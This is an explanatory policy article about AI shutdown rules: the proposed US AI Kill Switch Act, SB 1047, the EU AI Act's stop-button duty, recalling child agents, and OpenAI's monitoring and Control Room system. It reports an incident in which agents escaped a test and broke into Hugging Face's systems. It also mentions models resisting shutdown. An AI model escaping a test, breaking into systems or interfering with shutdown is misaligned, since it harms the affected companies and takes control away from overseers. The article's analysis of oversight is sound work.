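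The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The department would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would fail. A company that received an order at noon on a Monday and asked for reconsideration at the last moment could therefore wait until noon the following Monday for the outcome. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

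Fines would run up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, and the company might be able to afford to defy an order for a few days.

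The bill has no procedure for ending an order, no rule on who may approve a restart, and no compensation if the department turns out to have been wrong.

### What "shut down" would cover

The bill also leaves "shut down" undefined. The final 2024 version of an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, defined a "full shutdown" as ending the training of a covered model and the operation of the model and its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. The last condition answered a complaint from open-source developers, who can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. SB 1047 also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources of customers who were training such models.

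California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. Lieu and Moran's bill relies on similar thresholds.

SB 1047's definition makes clear which copies a developer has to stop. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, that would depend on how the department and the courts read its general wording.

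| What is running | Would an order reach it? |
|---|---|
| Workers that use a covered company's hosted model | Yes. If the company stops the model's output, it cuts off workers at every level, even those on no list. |
| Scripts, background tasks and credentials that workers left behind | Uncertain. The department could order any proportionate action, but companies wouldn't have to be able to find or cancel these. |
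| Downloaded copies on other people's machines | Probably not. The duties fall on companies that run a model and offer it as a service. |
| Agents that use several companies' models | Only in part. The department would have to order each covered company to act, and smaller models would fall outside the thresholds. |

In arguing that the bill is urgent, Lieu says that "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights developers keep private, are already breaking into other companies' systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). When the department updates the definitions, the bill requires it to consider how developers make weights available, so later rules could also cover companies that publish them. But those rules couldn't give the companies the ability to shut down models running on other people's computers.

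It is doubtful that the bill addresses the problems behind either the June order or the Hugging Face break-in, though the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) claims that it addresses both.

The break-in began during a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI didn't offer to anyone. The department could argue that the test stopped being "structured" once the agents had escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. It could also point to GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered a small share of the agents. OpenAI's lawyers would have had strong counterarguments.

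In June, the government feared what people might do with a model whose safeguards had failed, but the bill's emergency power requires an incident that has already occurred. The phrase "credible risk" appears only in connection with the graduated measures that companies might have to prepare, so the department might still have had to use export law.

### Supporters, critics and the bill's prospects

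Lieu argues that the June order shows why the thresholds and milder options have to be ready before an emergency. The government had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says in the announcement that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. He also worries that letting officials switch off a technology people use to communicate could threaten free speech. The article describes concerns that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to one incident, but the draft on Lieu's website is dated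 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. The timing may explain why the testing exemption fits the incident so badly.

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to a 1993 chip that gave the US government access to encrypted calls. Researchers found a serious flaw in that chip a year later. The comparison is weak in one respect, because officials would not get access to the companies' servers. As Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, the companies would carry out the orders themselves, and a company that sells access to a hosted model can already withdraw it. The article is more convincing on foreign customers. A European bank has reason to hesitate to rely on a model that the US government can order offline, although the June order showed that this risk exists without the bill.

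The bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants a vote before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce the bill again. In October, the Republican Brett Guthrie also supported requiring kill switches, as MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reported.

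The bill's chances may be better next year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, that Moran will co-chair a new cross-party group on AI safety, and that an association of business leaders has called for the government to have the authority to halt dangerous models. Lieu will join the House Democratic leadership in January. The bill will compete with the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, and which its Democratic sponsor is now rewriting.

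### Europe's stop button

The European Union's AI Act covers stopping AI systems, but the relevant duties don't apply yet. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that others can trace risks and monitor how the systems work.

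Other articles require a company that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the company has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the supplier. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which would have been long enough for the investigation at OpenAI.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking. An amendment that came into force in July moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts.

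The AI Act has no special rules for groups of agents. If a company sells an orchestrator and its workers as one high-risk system, the stop button presumably has to halt all of them, because the system is hardly in a safe state while its workers are still acting. The duty is less clear when one of those workers hands a task to another company's agent. The Act does require the supplier of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the companies whose AI or tools it builds in, covering the technical access and help it needs. That agreement is the natural place for those companies to promise to stop work on request and confirm that it has stopped.

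Many of the agents described so far would fall outside these rules. Rebooking flights and writing code aren't on the high-risk list, and the Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. Europe's law therefore has a gap similar to the one in the American bill.

### What happens to the children

Voluntary standards can deal with agents in more detail than these laws do. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has published a risk-management profile for AI agents. A review from CodeX, Stanford University's centre for law and computing, criticised the profile's treatment of shutdown on the ground that stopping a parent agent doesn't recall the child agents it has started.

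A rule on who may order a stop can make the problem of orphans worse. Suppose the travel agency's policy lets the night clerk stop "the rebooking agent". If that agent has started six workers, the clerk may have no clear permission to stop them, particularly if one runs on another team's account. The policy should let the clerk stop an agent and everything it started at any level, and revoke every permission it passed on. A supplier that has accepted part of the work needs the same rule in its contract.

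### Thirty minutes at OpenAI

After the July incident, OpenAI changed its rules on who may stop what. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

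Most importantly, the new rule requires a pause when staff are unsure, and anyone who wants to continue has to show that nothing is wrong. On 27 June, the on-call staff had traced a real alert to its source and still let the run continue. If OpenAI had applied the new rule to the alert of 19 July and paged the teams at once, the pause would have been due at 12:33, about five hours before the stops began at 17:37.

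The monitoring rule first covered reinforcement learning training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a stronger model, monitoring extended to all use with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored work by about 20%. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was monitoring its frontier models in most settings, including all internal use with tools.

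A pause that staff are "expected" to order can still fail if nobody answers the alert. OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that it was working on software to end evaluations when staff don't respond. It also promised to settle who decides whether to pause, isolate systems, inform affected parties and approve a restart.

The company has since introduced a central service called Control Room, which must authorise research jobs before they can get output from a model. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that a job stops getting output within 35 seconds of a stop order, but OpenAI has published no independent tests of this. If the alert and the staff's decision each take their full half hour, the 35 seconds are about 1% of the total, so speeding up decisions would save far more time than speeding up the switch.

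A company can let software order a stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report, explains that the model monitoring training can order a stop itself. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks every request until it is working again, though this initially applies only to frontier research. OpenAI has accepted that it will sometimes stop harmless work. That is reasonable for research jobs, where a mistaken stop mostly causes delay, but a hospital would need a different rule.

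Other companies' published rules deal mainly with whether to develop or release a model, and less with an incident in progress. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers future models that might interfere with attempts to shut them down, and requires a safety review before certain releases and large internal deployments. xAI's August 2025 framework comes closer to a stop rule, since it provides for a temporary full shutdown if letting a system run would unjustifiably raise the risk of a catastrophe. But it sets no deadline like OpenAI's 30 minutes.

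Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It has since delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It told TechCrunch that this decision was independent of any security incidents.

Companies that pause in this way risk falling behind competitors. OpenAI complains that it paused its own training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and proposes common limits on how capable models may become without sufficient safeguards. It does not specify who would enforce these limits or what role governments would play.
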